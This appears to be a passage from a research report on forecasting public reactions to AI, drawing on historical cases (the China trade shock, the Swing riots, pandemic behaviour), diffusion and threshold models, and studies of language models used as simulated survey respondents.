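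Wrongly predicting panic can do harm. Clarke writes that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operator's representatives understated the danger to keep people calm. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* gives the example of emergency crews who expect a crowd to panic and so hold back a clear fire warning, which puts more people at risk. Silence can also cause disorder. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident* reports that people may refuse decontamination if nobody explains why they need it. An official handling a serious AI-enabled cyberattack could make the same mistake by saying too little about which services were still safe to use.

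### Getting used to strange weather

When a change is gradual, people may stop remarking on it. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly people do this with unusual weather. They collected 2.18 billion tweets that people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county each week were about the weather. They compared those counts with the county's recent temperatures and its temperatures in the 1980s.

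People commented a lot when a week was unusually cold, but they stopped mentioning it once that time of year had been just as cold for more than five years in a row. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

This has an odd consequence when the climate warms steadily. Suppose the temperature rises by $s$ degrees a year and people compare today's weather with the weather $L$ years ago. The difference they notice is

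$$sL ,$$

which stays the same however hot it gets. If a place warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare it with four years ago, they notice a difference of 0.2°C, even after a century has added 5°C. Moore and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation, using climate projections for a world with high emissions. Measured against the shifting baseline, temperatures stayed only slightly above normal for the whole century, and about a quarter of years felt cooler than expected.

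People who had stopped mentioning the weather still seemed to suffer from it, so a drop in complaints doesn't show that they had adapted. When Moore and colleagues scored the mood of tweets that contained no weather words, they found that extreme temperatures still made it worse after five to ten years of exposure.

The tweets cover less than three years, so the researchers inferred that people get used to unusual temperatures by comparing places with different histories, not by following the same people over time. The results for hot weather are also less precise than those for cold. But the finding that what people talk about can differ from how they feel is a useful warning to anyone who plans to track the response to AI through news coverage or social media.

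### Places recovered, but the workers often didn't

Imports from China let economists see unusually clearly how workers adjust to losing an industry. Chinese goods rose from 0.6% of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared local areas that had specialised in products China came to export, such as furniture and toys, with areas that hadn't. American furniture jobs could have fallen for other reasons, so they used China's sales to other rich countries to estimate how much of the import growth came from changes in China. If Chinese furniture sales were also growing fast in Germany and Japan, the cause was probably in China.

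"The China Syndrome" (2013) attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. In the affected areas, wages fell, a smaller share of people were in work, and many ended up on disability benefits. Disability payments per person rose more than thirty times as much as payments from the federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to trade. Trade aid is temporary, whereas most people who go onto disability benefits stay on them until they retire or die.

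For Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, the researchers followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. They measured the exposure of each area $i$ as

$$\Delta IP_i = \sum_j s_{ij}\,\Delta IP_j ,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the share of the area's workers in industry $j$ and $\Delta IP_j$ is the increase in China's share of the market for that industry's products. If a fifth of a town's workers made furniture, and China gained 30 percentage points of the furniture market, furniture alone would add 6 points to the town's exposure.

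The table shows, in percentage points, how areas with exposure one standard deviation higher differed from others. The job rows use the working-age population in 2000 as the base, and the last row uses the population at the time.

| | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Share of working-age people with a job | −1.4 | about −1 |

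By 2019 the exposed areas had more than replaced the lost jobs, yet a smaller share of their people were working. This was possible because their populations had grown relative to those of other areas. For example, if a town goes from 1,000 adults and 700 jobs to 1,045 adults and 721 jobs, it gains 21 jobs, but the share of adults in work falls from 70% to 69%.

The new jobs went mostly to people new to the American workforce, including many young adults who had been children in 2000 and immigrants in their first American job. These jobs were often in lower-paying services such as shops, schools and hospitality. People who worked in manufacturing in 2000 were more likely to be out of work or in worse-paid jobs, and those who started with less education and lower pay fared worst.

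These workers also became less likely to take a job in another area, the opposite of what standard economic models predicted. Autor and colleagues don't have a firm explanation. Falling house prices may have made it cheaper to stay, and pensions and public health insurance for older residents may have kept money coming into the area. Before the shock, many economists had expected workers to move to other places and industries, which would spread the damage thinly. They had some reason to doubt this, because earlier research had found that workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less.

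All these estimates compare more exposed areas with less exposed ones, so they can't measure how Chinese trade affected the whole country. They also leave out benefits everyone shared, such as cheaper goods.

### Breaking the machines

In 1830, English farm labourers responded much more violently to a new technology, the threshing machine. Threshing, which means beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of about five. That August, labourers in Kent began to attack the machines, and the unrest grew into the "Captain Swing" riots, with more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. The army eventually put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

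Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to work out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

This comparison could understate the machines' effect if fear of riots kept some farmers from buying them, or overstate it if some other feature of a parish led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked at soil. Early threshing machines were only worth using on wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the mood of their labourers. Those parishes had fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been no calmer before then.

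Using the soil data, they estimate that each extra machine led to more than six riots, while the simple comparison gives about 0.4. The larger estimate shouldn't be taken literally, given that the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Their records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertisements mentioning one. Wheat-growing areas might also have differed in ways that the soil data can't rule out. But it would be surprising if the machines had no effect at all.

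Machines seem to have led to fewer riots where labourers had other options. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers had once kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work well on smaller groups of parishes. They also didn't observe whether anyone left for a job in a town, only how far away the town was.

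Threshing machines are a better guide to where people rioted than to when. Andrew Meikle invented the machine in 1786, and it spread faster after 1810, but the riots came only after a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium.

### Using AI and resenting it

Most people in 2026 are still early in their experience of AI compared with any of these cases. Their worry about jobs exceeds any visible damage, but it has led to little action so far. Hardly any participants in Battiston and colleagues' experiment signed a petition.

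People who have organised against AI have usually had a specific opponent close to them, such as an employer or the developer of a local project. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Residents of many American towns have fought plans for data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, because of their noise and demand for electricity and water.

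People can use a technology more and more while becoming more hostile to it, as happened with Chinese imports. Someone in a furniture town could buy a cheap Chinese sofa and still be angry that the local factory had closed. Refusing to buy the sofa would have cost her money without bringing the factory back. A copywriter who dislikes AI is in a similar position. If her competitors use it to work faster, she may have to use it too or lose clients, and her refusal wouldn't slow the technology down. Her use of AI is therefore evidence that it helps her when everyone else has it, but not that she is glad it exists.

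Use of a technology can also grow among some people while hostility to it grows among others. In 1830 farmers bought threshing machines and labourers broke them, so a national survey would have found an increase in both use and anger. The equivalent today might be a manager who likes AI because it cuts her costs and an assistant who expects to lose his job to it.

Using AI might make people more worried about it. A paralegal who has watched it finish a morning's work in a minute has a better reason to fear for her job than someone who has only read about it. But she may also see its mistakes every day and stop worrying. Researchers can't determine which effect is stronger from surveys that question a new group each year. They would need to follow the same people from before they started using AI, and ask separately whether they find it useful and whether they want it to spread.

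Until then, rising use is weak evidence that the public accepts AI or that opposition will stay small, since people who depend on a tool at work can still vote to restrict the company that makes it.

### Which features decide the response?

The five cases differ in too many ways to settle why people respond one way rather than another. Comparisons within a single case are more useful, and the clearest concern personal danger. During the pandemic in 2020, people stayed away from shops more when more of their neighbours had died, and they especially avoided crowded ones. They could reduce their own risk immediately by staying home, but a worker who fears that AI will take her job in three years has no such option. The pandemic is therefore a reasonable guide to how people would react to a wave of AI-enabled fraud, when they could stop using a service the same afternoon, but a poor guide to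 how they would react to gradual job losses.

The research on panic is also about immediate danger, and it should apply fairly well to an AI accident that hits one city. But Quarantelli's conclusions are mainly about disasters in a single community, and he thought larger catastrophes were different in kind. There is much less evidence about how people would behave if the same systems failed everywhere and nobody could send help.

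Alternative work probably matters a great deal, though jobs elsewhere may not be a realistic option. English labourers near factory towns seem to have rioted less, but after the China shock, American factory workers could move anywhere in the country and mostly stayed put. AI may affect office work in every city at once and could leave workers with few better places to go. But office workers tend to have more education than the factory workers who did worst after the shock, which could make it easier for them to change occupation. It is hard to say which difference will matter more.

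The evidence on **speed** is weaker. Slow change can make people stop commenting, as they did with the weather, but it doesn't guarantee calm or a good recovery: threshing machines had been spreading for decades before the riots. If AI progress accelerates, people may not get used to it as they do to steady warming. In the formula $sL$, a larger $s$ means a larger difference from what people remember, so each year would seem stranger than the last. This assumes that people judge technology as they judge weather, which nobody has shown.

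Having **someone to blame** plausibly affects where people direct their anger, though no case isolates its effect. A farm labourer in 1830 knew whose barn the machine was in. A heatwave has no owner to confront, and the factories that competed with American workers were on the other side of the world. Autor and colleagues cite research linking the decline of manufacturing areas to political extremism, so some of those workers' anger may have gone into politics instead. AI systems often run in distant buildings, but the employer who installs one is usually close by. Today's workers can also vote, which farm labourers in 1830 could not, so they have a way to fight back without destroying property.

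If the Swing riots are any guide, the most serious unrest over AI is likely to start where a well-known local employer replaces many people at once and there is little other work nearby. Predicting the date would be much harder, because threshing machines had existed for 44 years before labourers in Kent began to smash them.

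## How can human responses be written into a mathematical model?

To calculate how people will respond to a technology, a modeller has to describe their behaviour with a rule. The rule might be that people buy what their friends have bought, or that they stay home when many others are dying. Any such rule will be too simple, but writing it as an equation makes the assumption about people explicit and lets others work out what follows from it.

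### Buying what other people have bought

The best-known rule for the spread of a new product comes from Frank Bass, who published it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He assumed that people are more likely to buy a product when more people already own it. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, give a version that works year by year:

$$n_t = \left(p + q\,\frac{N_{t-1}}{M}\right)(M - N_{t-1}) .$$

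Here $M$ is the number of people who will ever buy the product, $N_{t-1}$ is the number who had bought it by the end of last year, and $n_t$ is the number of new buyers this year. The second bracket is the number of people who haven't bought yet, and the first is the chance that each of them buys this year. Part of that chance, $p$, stays the same however many people own the product. The rest grows as more people own it and talk about it, and $q$ measures the strength of that effect.

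Lilien and colleagues use the example of a room temperature control unit with a market of 16 million people, a $p$ of 0.1 and a $q$ of 0.41. In the first year there is nobody to copy, so 10% of the market, or 1.6 million people, buy one. In the second year the chance of buying rises to 14.1%, and 2.03 million of the remaining 14.4 million people buy. Sales peak at 2.54 million in the fourth year, then fall because fewer people are left to buy. The total number of owners climbs faster and faster, then levels off, which gives the S-shaped curve common in forecasts of new technology. If $q$ is smaller than $p$, the curve has no S shape and sales are highest at the launch, as they are for a blockbuster film.

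Bass tested the model on past sales of eleven household products, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peaks well. *Diffusion of New Products* reports that the same pattern has appeared across many products and countries. But most of the data come from products that succeeded, so a forecaster who borrows $p$ and $q$ from them will predict success for any product. Another limitation is that everyone in the model's market eventually buys, and nobody discourages others from buying.

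The size of the market is particularly hard to estimate early on. The first two years of sales in the example fit a market of 16 million and a market of 32 million equally well, if the larger market has a $p$ of 0.05 and a $q$ of about 0.34. Even in the third year, sales in the two cases would differ by only about 5%.

### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that AI has spread faster than almost any technology in history. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. Later technologies spread faster, and if that trend had continued, a product launched in 2022 would have needed about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week just under two years after its launch, and 30% about six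 months later.

Bass's model gives a way to compare this with ordinary products. If we ignore $p$ and assume that everyone will eventually use the technology, then growth from a share $F_1$ to a share $F_2$ in $T$ years implies

$$q = \frac{1}{T}\left(\ln\frac{F_2}{1-F_2} - \ln\frac{F_1}{1-F_1}\right).$$

Going from 10% to 30% in half a year requires a $q$ of about 2.7. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing course notes, gives averages of 0.38 to 0.53 for past products. By this measure, ChatGPT spread at least five times as fast as past products did on average.

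But other figures make AI's spread look ordinary. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports a survey in which the share of American adults under 65 using generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026. The model can match that rise with a $q$ of only 0.39. If no more than 70% of adults will ever use generative AI, the same figures give a $q$ of 0.83. Epoch AI's estimate covers one product during its boom and relies partly on web traffic, while the survey covers all generative AI at a later stage, so they could both be accurate.

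Other comparisons also disagree. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer, while the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* finds that it spread about as fast. Changes in survey wording also make the figures harder to compare. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some of any jump in the figures around that date would come from the new question.

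Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known sceptics of rapid change, think the number of users is a poor measure of AI's effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that these effects will be gradual even if AI's capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because workers have to learn to use it and firms, laws and institutions have to change. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In a slide presentation, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it.

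The St. Louis Fed's figures support him on the depth of AI use. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them. A common measure of what AI can do predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8% do, probably because they handle private records. Other occupations use AI more than predicted. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice the predicted share.

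The number of people who use AI at all has grown quickly, but the amount of work they do with it has grown much less. The two sides could accept both facts and still disagree about what happens next. Sarma and colleagues describe a case for rapid change in which very capable AI could adapt itself to each firm and solve its own deployment problems. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving the system won't remove them.

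The argument is about whether better AI would raise $p$, $q$ and $M$. Bass's model can't settle it because it holds all three fixed. The St. Louis Fed found that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. This suggests that people will use AI more as they gain experience, though those who started early may simply have been keener.

### Why one person can decide whether a riot happens

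Buyers in Bass's model copy each other gradually. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied a more abrupt kind of copying in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model of a riot, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before she joins.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of rioters they must see before joining in. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join them.

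The two crowds are almost identical, with the average threshold rising only from 49.5 to 49.51. But Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would probably describe one as a radical mob and the other as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

This example is fragile by design, because only one person has each threshold. In a crowd of thousands, many people would share each threshold and one person's nerves would rarely matter. The sensitivity survives in another form, though. If $F(r)$ is the share of people whose threshold is at or below $r$, the share rioting in the next round is

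$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the riot stops at about 4 people. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins. Granovetter found a jump of this kind.

A poll measuring average anger would not detect the difference. To predict a protest over AI layoffs, a forecaster would need to know how willingness to act varies across the crowd, and especially how many people would go first. People may not know how willing they are to act, or may not admit it. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed one. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Now Out of Never* (1991), used a similar model to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many participants. Citizens had hidden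 their opposition, so nobody could see how few early protesters it would take to bring out the rest.

A small event decides when the first few people act, which may be why it was easier to predict where the threshing-machine riots would happen than when. A good forecast for a town full of angry people would give a high probability to almost nothing happening, a lower probability to a very large disturbance, and little to anything in between. Forecasters would need to revise it quickly once people began to join.

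One weakness of the model is that, after any riot, someone can invent thresholds that would have produced it. Unless researchers measure the thresholds beforehand, the model can show why protests are hard to predict but doesn't help much to predict them. It also leaves out the police and treats friends and strangers as equally persuasive, although Granovetter discussed ways to give friends more weight.

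### Simulating people one at a time

Agent-based models can include complications like these because they track each simulated person separately. Fofanah's simulated job market is one example. Another is the epidemic model in *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* (Manrubia and Zanette, 2022), which had as many as 10 million simulated people.

Each person in their model has a changing willingness to take risks. At every step the computer does the following:

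- It lowers everyone's willingness in proportion to the share of the population who are infected.
- It decides at random who goes out, with bolder people more likely to.
- It infects some of those who went out. The more infected people there are, the higher the chance.
- It makes those who went out and stayed healthy a little bolder, up to their own natural limit.

Nobody in the model coordinates with anybody else, and there is no government. There is one big wave of infections if people ignore the danger, but there can be several smaller ones if they respond to it. In one run, people regained their confidence slowly and there were three waves. When they regained it four times as fast, there were nine.

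To fit a model like this to real data, a modeller guesses the unknown numbers, such as how quickly people regain confidence, runs the simulation and measures how far the result is from what happened. She keeps the closest guesses, varies them slightly and tries again, requiring a closer match each time. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) used this method on simpler epidemic models, with 1,000 sets of guesses in each round and up to ten rounds. This leaves a range of values that all fit reasonably well, and a wider range means that the data do less to pin down the unknown numbers.

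She can't use the method to check whether she chose the right rules. A record of three waves also fits the other models that Manrubia and Zanette list, which produce repeated waves from quite different causes, including delayed reactions, the seasons, and governments imposing and lifting restrictions.

The choice of rule matters once something new happens. Suppose a drug halves the number of deaths without reducing infections. If people respond to infections, as they do in Manrubia and Zanette's model, they will stay as careful as before. If they respond to deaths, they will become less careful and infections will rise. Both rules might fit data from before the drug equally well. An agent-based model usually has more rules than a simpler one, so it has more ways to fit past data with incorrect rules. Data on individual behaviour, such as how many people each person meets, can eliminate some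 of these incorrect rules.

### An epidemic that frightens people

A much smaller model can capture the feedback between fear and disease without simulating anyone individually. Let $S$ be the number of people who can still catch the disease, $I$ the number who are infectious and $N$ the population. Then

$$\text{new infections per day} = \beta\,\frac{S I}{N}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\beta_0}{1+\zeta d} .$$

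The transmission rate $\beta$ depends on how much contact people have. It starts at $\beta_0$ and falls as people perceive more deaths per day, $d$. The parameter $\zeta$ measures how strongly they react.

Suppose each infectious person would infect three others if nobody changed their behaviour, and $\zeta$ is 0.05. At 10 deaths a day, people cut their contacts by a third, so each case leads to two more. At 40 deaths a day, they cut them by two-thirds, so each case leads to only one more and the epidemic stops growing. If deaths rise above 40 a day, people become more careful and cases fall, but if deaths drop below 40, people relax and cases rise again. Once half the population is immune, the epidemic stops growing at 10 deaths a day, because cutting contacts by a third is then enough.

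In reality, people react late, so deaths rise and fall in waves instead of holding steady. People die weeks after they catch the disease, and it takes longer still for the news to change how others behave. By the time deaths reach 40 a day, many people who will die later have already caught it. Deaths keep rising past that level, people stay home for longer than they would have needed to, cases fall a long way, and people go out again.

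### How the COVID-19 forecasts did

In 2020 most forecasting teams left this loop out. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) compared 61 models that teams had submitted to a collection run with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They scored 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths, made between April 2020 and March 2021 for up to 20 weeks ahead. They could confirm only one model in which rising deaths changed behaviour. In that model, governments imposed restrictions when daily deaths passed 8 per million people.

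Models that fitted a curve to past deaths did fairly well for the first month or so. Beyond four or five weeks, models that simulated how the disease passes between people did better. The models that did best on average simulated transmission and corrected their estimate of current infections against the latest data before forecasting.

A crude forecast that deaths would stay at their current level beat many of the models. Rahmandad and colleagues think the feedback explains this, because fear and relaxation keep pulling the epidemic towards the point where each case leads to one more. Assuming no change was therefore a decent guess about the effect of human behaviour, even though the forecast didn't model it.

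To test the idea, they built a simple model called SEIRb. It includes the behavioural feedback from deaths to contact, a seasonal effect and a correction to the latest data, but leaves out age, travel, hospitals and vaccines. Its forecasts beat the median forecast of all the models, which is usually hard to do, and it ranked second among individual models for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. Without the behavioural feedback, the model did worse than the median and most of the individual models.

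SEIRb was built after the events it forecast, so its high rank against teams that forecast in real time is weak evidence. The comparison between SEIRb with and without behaviour is better evidence, because both versions had the same benefit of hindsight. But American states had their waves of infection at similar times, so the thousands of forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. The best models' lead over the no-change forecast also stopped growing after 12 weeks.

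Pant and colleagues found that a model that leaves out behaviour can also misrepresent the disease itself. They fitted four models to deaths in 19 states and Washington, DC, between March and July 2020. One model kept contact constant, and the other three reduced it as deaths rose, each with a slightly different formula. All three fitted better than the constant-contact model in at least 18 of the 20 places.

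The constant-contact model underestimated how contagious the virus was. In the typical place, its estimate of how many people each case would infect at the start was 1.26 lower than the estimate from one of the behavioural models. It also overestimated how many people would catch the virus in total, typically by about 3 percentage points of the population. Both errors arise because the model uses one fixed rate. Early growth was fast and the later decline was slow, so a rate fitted to both is too low at the start. With a fixed rate, the epidemic can also end only by running out of people to infect, so the model predicts too many infections.

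Pant and colleagues checked this using artificial data with known answers and found the same two errors. They also proved that, for a given starting contagiousness, a response that lowers transmission can never increase the total number of infections. The better fit to real data is weaker evidence, because the behavioural models had one extra number to adjust. The constant-contact model also did better than the main behavioural one in some places, including New York, where people certainly changed their behaviour. Deaths there fell about as sharply as they had risen, which could mean a weak response or a very fast one.

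Something similar could happen with forecasts of AI. If public resistance is already slowing adoption in some industries, a model that leaves it out would represent the slow pace as a feature of the technology. It would underestimate how quickly AI would spread if the resistance ended, and might overestimate how far AI would spread if the resistance grew. Nobody has tested this yet. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) notes that there are still only a few formal models of how AI spreads.

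### When the rules themselves change

The economist Robert Lucas raised a more basic problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists at the time advised governments using equations that they had fitted to past data, such as how much people spend when their income rises. Lucas argued that those habits depended on what people expected, and that their expectations depended on the policies they had lived under. In symbols, people's behaviour $y$ depends on their circumstances $x$ through a rule with parameters $\theta$, but $\theta$ itself depends on the regime $\lambda$:

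$$y = F\big(x,\theta(\lambda)\big).$$

A modeller who estimates $\theta$ under one regime and uses it to predict behaviour under another will get the wrong answer, however good the original data were.

Suppose a worker with 30 years left until retirement loses her job in an ordinary recession and expects to find a similar one in six months. She has lost one-sixtieth of her future earnings, so if she has savings to draw on, she could cover the loss by cutting her spending by less than 2%. Now suppose AI has taken over her occupation and she expects to earn half as much for the rest of her career. Even with the same savings, she might need to cut her spending by half. A model fitted to past recessions would badly underestimate how much AI layoffs reduce demand. Real workers often have few savings and cut back more in recessions than this, but the difference between the two cases would still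 be large.

The critique applies to the epidemic models too. Rahmandad and colleagues stopped their comparison in March 2021 because vaccines and new variants then changed the course of the pandemic, and they warn that SEIRb might need more detail to account for them. A vaccinated person has less reason to stay home when deaths rise, so a $\zeta$ estimated before vaccines would be too high.

When a transition has no precedent, the existing data were collected under different conditions, and there are no data yet from the transition itself. In *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024) tested how serious the lack of new data is. They generated 100 artificial epidemics with the behavioral epidemic model SEIRb, then tried to recover the parameter values they had used. The test was unrealistically easy because they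 knew the model was correct and the death counts contained no errors.

Sixty days of data were enough to estimate how contagious the disease was, but not how strongly or quickly people would react, because they had barely begun to do so. Estimates of their reaction became reliable only after the first wave. At 60 days, a model that ignored behaviour gave forecasts with 11% less error than the correct model, so a modeller comparing their early records would have chosen the wrong one. At 120 days, the error of the model that ignored behaviour was about three times that of the correct model.

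This is a reason to be careful with AI forecasts that have done well so far while ignoring politics and public reaction. They may have done well because the reaction hasn't started.

Lucas's own answer was to model what people want and know, and derive their behaviour from that. Preferences might stay the same when policies change, even if habits don't. The savings models of Chow and colleagues and of Maresca follow this approach. It is appealing for AI because it can predict behaviour in conditions nobody has lived through, but it still requires assumptions about what people will believe and want. The households in Maresca's model save more or less depending on how they think AI wealth will be shared, and no past data show what people will believe about that. A technology that changes how people spend their days might also change what they want. Such models have not always been more stable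 in practice, either. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) found that some models of monetary policy with forward-looking people were less stable across policy changes than older models based on past habits.

Modellers can also test whether a conclusion holds under several behavioural rules. If a policy works whether people respond to infections or to deaths, the choice between those rules matters less. However, people may behave in a way that none of the tested rules describes. Some researchers try to avoid writing rules at all by asking language models to answer as members of the public would, though those models were also trained on data from before the change.

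Collecting data on behaviour early looks more promising. When Osi and Ghaffarzadegan added data on how much contact people were having, the forecast error fell by only 8% at 60 days. At 120 days, the error was 79% lower than at the start if the model included the contact data and 36% lower if it didn't. By the end of the first year, the contact data made no difference because the data on deaths contained enough information. Small samples also helped considerably. For AI, the equivalent would be to follow a few thousand workers in the most exposed occupations, starting before layoffs begin, and record what they spend, whether they retrain and how they vote.

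## Can language models stand in for the public?

A researcher can ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to answer questions as a particular person would, instead of writing rules for human behaviour. These simulated respondents cost much less than real ones, and they can answer questions about mass layoffs that haven't happened. Companies already sell them to pollsters and marketers. According to The Straits Times' *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling*, the news site Axios reported a poll finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses, then had to clarify that the start-up Aaru had simulated the whole poll.

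How well a language model can stand in for the public depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose 50 people in a town of 100 support a tax on AI. A simulation that predicts the other 50 are the supporters gets the average exactly right but every individual wrong. Another simulation might get the number of supporters wrong but correctly predict which of two leaflets would persuade more people to support the tax.

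### How to simulate a person

Early simulations used very little information about individual people. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 short demographic descriptions and compared its answers with surveys of similar people. *Generative Agents* (2023), a study led by the computer scientist Joon Sung Park, put simulated characters with memories and plans in a small virtual town. A hundred people judged how believable the characters' interview answers were. The characters weren't copies of real people, so nobody could check their answers against a real person's.

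Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made that check possible by simulating 1,052 real Americans. The version they revised in 2026 works like this:

1. An AI interviewer talks to each participant for about two hours, covering their life story and their views on society. The participant then fills in surveys and plays games for real money.
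2. The researchers put the interview transcript, the survey answers or both into a prompt, leaving out the answers they want to predict.
3. The prompt instructs the model, Claude Opus 5.5, to imitate the participant and answer up to four questions.
4. The researchers compare each answer with the participant's own. They also ask the participants again two weeks later, since people don't always agree with themselves.

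A researcher can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on some people's answers to better predict other people's. The table shows how often each method matched participants' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
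| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same participant two weeks later | 79.5% |

The first version of this study became known for an accuracy of 85%, which means that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people repeated their own answers when asked again. In the revised study, giving everyone the most common answer to each question would score about 75% on the same scale. The interviews clearly help, but by less than readers might assume from the 85% figure.

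### Does knowing more about someone help?

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test using digital twins, simulated respondents that each represent one real person. They built the twins from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job.

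Each simulated answer was scored by how close it came to the person's real answer, with 1 as a perfect match. The twins averaged 0.748. Simulations that used only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, and a model with no information about the person averaged 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, because a random point on a seven-point scale is often fairly near the real one.

The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is more informative, since it measures whether people who score high on a question have twins who also score high. It averaged about 0.2, so the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

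Park and colleagues got a much larger benefit from personal detail. They used a newer model, but the kind of question probably matters too. In their interviews, participants directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten. In the money games, which the interviews barely covered, the detailed simulations were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone.

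Personal detail therefore seems to help most when the question resembles something the person has already talked about. An interview recorded in 2026 may contain plenty about a person's politics and religion but little about how they would live if AI took over their occupation.

### Averages and the spread of opinion

Pollsters can tolerate errors about individuals if the errors cancel out, but they often don't. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate each respondent in three of its 2026 surveys. Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the simulated results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average. The error was about 15 points for Black adults and 16 for Republicans.

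Some of the errors look like stereotypes. In the simulation, 97% of Hispanic adults were likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 42% of real Hispanic adults who said they were. The simulation also had 86% of Democrats calling billionaires' fortunes bad for the country, compared with 45% of real Democrats.

Adding more simulated people doesn't fix this, because they all share whatever bias the model has. In an ordinary survey, a larger sample brings the average closer to the truth because the people in it differ at random. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average was typically off by about as much as a survey of ten people would be, even though they had far more than ten twins. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million simulated personas, which would allow very fine breakdowns by group but would not reduce a shared bias.

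Simulated respondents also agree with each other more than real people do. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of simulated respondents said China gains more than the United States from trade between the two, compared with 42% of real Americans. Park and colleagues found that the spread of simulated answers was 70% of the real spread when the prompt included only demographics, and 87% when it included interviews and surveys.

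### Predicting what changes people's minds

Language models do better at predicting experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments, with 469 effects and about 119,000 participants, for *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026). They had GPT-4 simulate people's answers under each version of an experiment and used the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. They remained accurate for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorised the results.

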